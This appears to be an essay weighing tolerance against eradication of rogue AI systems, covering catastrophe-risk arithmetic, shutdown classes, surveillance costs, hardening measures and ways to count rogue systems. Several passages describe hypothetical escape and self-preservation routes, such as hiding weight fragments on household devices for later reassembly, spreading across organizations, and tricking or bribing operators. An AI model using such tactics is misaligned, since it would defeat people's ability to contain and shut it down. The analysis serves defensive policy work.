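How much safer people would be with fewer rogue AIs depends on how easily each one could cause a catastrophe. If each of 100 systems has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, removing half of them cuts the yearly risk from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. If each has a one-in-ten chance, removing half cuts the risk only from almost 100 percent to 99.5 percent.

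Bostrom argues convincingly about what would happen if mass destruction became easy, but he leaves open whether a technology that would make it easy exists. He also thinks a weapon could be fairly easy to make without threatening civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. The case against tolerating rogue AI is therefore much stronger if a single successful attack could do that much damage.

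### What eradication would cost

Trying to eradicate rogue AI could be worse than tolerating it, even if toleration is dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down an AI is fairly straightforward if it is confined to data centers, but that tracking down rogue systems might be effectively impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that switching off the original system may not stop a process that has spread across several organizations, or undo what other people and machines have already done with its output.

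Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses into three classes:

- Class 0 measures include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, and affect at most one data center.
- Class 1 measures shut down cloud regions or parts of the internet.
- Class 2 measures cut off electricity or industrial production, and would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

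Gruetzemacher would use each class of response only when the threatened damage is about as large as the damage the response would do. For an unlikely catastrophe, the comparison has to include the chance that it happens and the chance that the response prevents it. Suppose cutting the power would kill 10 million people, while leaving the rogue systems alone carries a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion. Leaving them alone would then kill 80 million people on average, so the shutdown looks worthwhile. But if the shutdown had only a 10 percent chance of ending the threat for good, it would save 8 million lives on average and kill 10 million people.

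Ending the threat for good would be hard. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may start up again when the measures against it end. It could hide pieces of its weights on household devices, with a program to reassemble them when news reports suggest that restrictions are easing. Nobody has seen a system do this, but people with stored copies could also restart one.

Replacing the affected networks and computers would give nearly complete confidence that the rogue AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do so unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. Vermeer, of the research organization RAND, proposes an AI that hunts and destroys rogue systems. Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably need as much freedom as its target, so it could become a new rogue AI.

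A country acting alone would also leave systems running abroad. Gruetzemacher argues that governments would have to cooperate or violate each other's sovereignty to deal with a widely spread population.

Preventing new releases would require watching people as well as machines. Bostrom gives an example of very intensive surveillance in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of an attack. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Monitoring only large data centers would intrude much less, but it could miss a small model running on a single processor.

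The larger drawback of universal surveillance is the power it would give to whoever ran it. A government able to find every rogue AI could also find all its opponents. If such a system had a 0.2 percent chance each year of producing a permanent dictatorship, the chance over a century would be 18 percent, about twice the risk over the same period from a rogue population with a constant yearly risk of 0.1 percent. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance has serious potential downsides but says almost nothing about them because he considers them well known.

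Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance and policing could also radicalize people and enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who would destroy civilization if they could. If surveillance stopped 90 percent of attacks but made ten times as many people attempt one, just as many would succeed. Ćirković's main illustration is a character in a novel, so the size of this effect is unknown.

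### Limiting what each rogue system can do

Governments could reduce the risk, even without finding any rogue AIs, by making catastrophes harder to cause. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. A rogue system that designed a dangerous virus would then have to get its order past one of those companies. The same check would apply to terrorists, so it would be useful even if rogue AI never became common.

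Gruetzemacher proposes that robots stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorization from people, and that operators be able to shut down power stations physically, in a way no hacker can override. Better food reserves and backup power would also make emergency shutdowns less deadly, so leaders would be more willing to order them. A rogue system trying to survive would then have more reason to avoid provoking those leaders.

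These measures seem a better first investment than trying to eradicate every system, because they still work if some systems remain hidden. They can't guarantee safety, since they protect only against forms of attack people have thought of, and a rogue system might trick or bribe the people who operate the controls.

### Measurements that would decide

A long record without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that rogue AI could be tolerated safely. With a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, there would still be a 60 percent chance of avoiding one for 50 years. Little visible harm can also be a sign that a group is strong. UNODC cites an analysis in which a very high presence of organized crime led to fewer homicides in Mexican municipalities. Governments would therefore have to estimate the risk from its components instead of relying on the record.

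Investigators could estimate the number of rogue systems the way ecologists count wild animals. If one team finds 40 systems, a second team working independently finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the total is about 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to find the same careless systems. Investigators could check for this by hiding harmless test agents of varying skill and recording how many the teams found and how long it took.

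Researchers could measure the danger from each system by testing the best freely available models every year in closed copies of real networks, with that year's defenses. They would need to test groups of agents as well as single ones, and include a simulated crisis in which some defenders were busy elsewhere. If success rates kept rising despite better defenses, tolerating the population would be getting more dangerous even if its size stayed the same. Biological risks would need separate tests that stopped short of making anything harmful.

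The case for eradication depends on how often rogue systems come back and how much harm a shutdown would do. Governments could estimate that harm by closing one cloud region for a few hours, with warning, and counting the hospitals, food distributors and water companies that could not keep operating without it.
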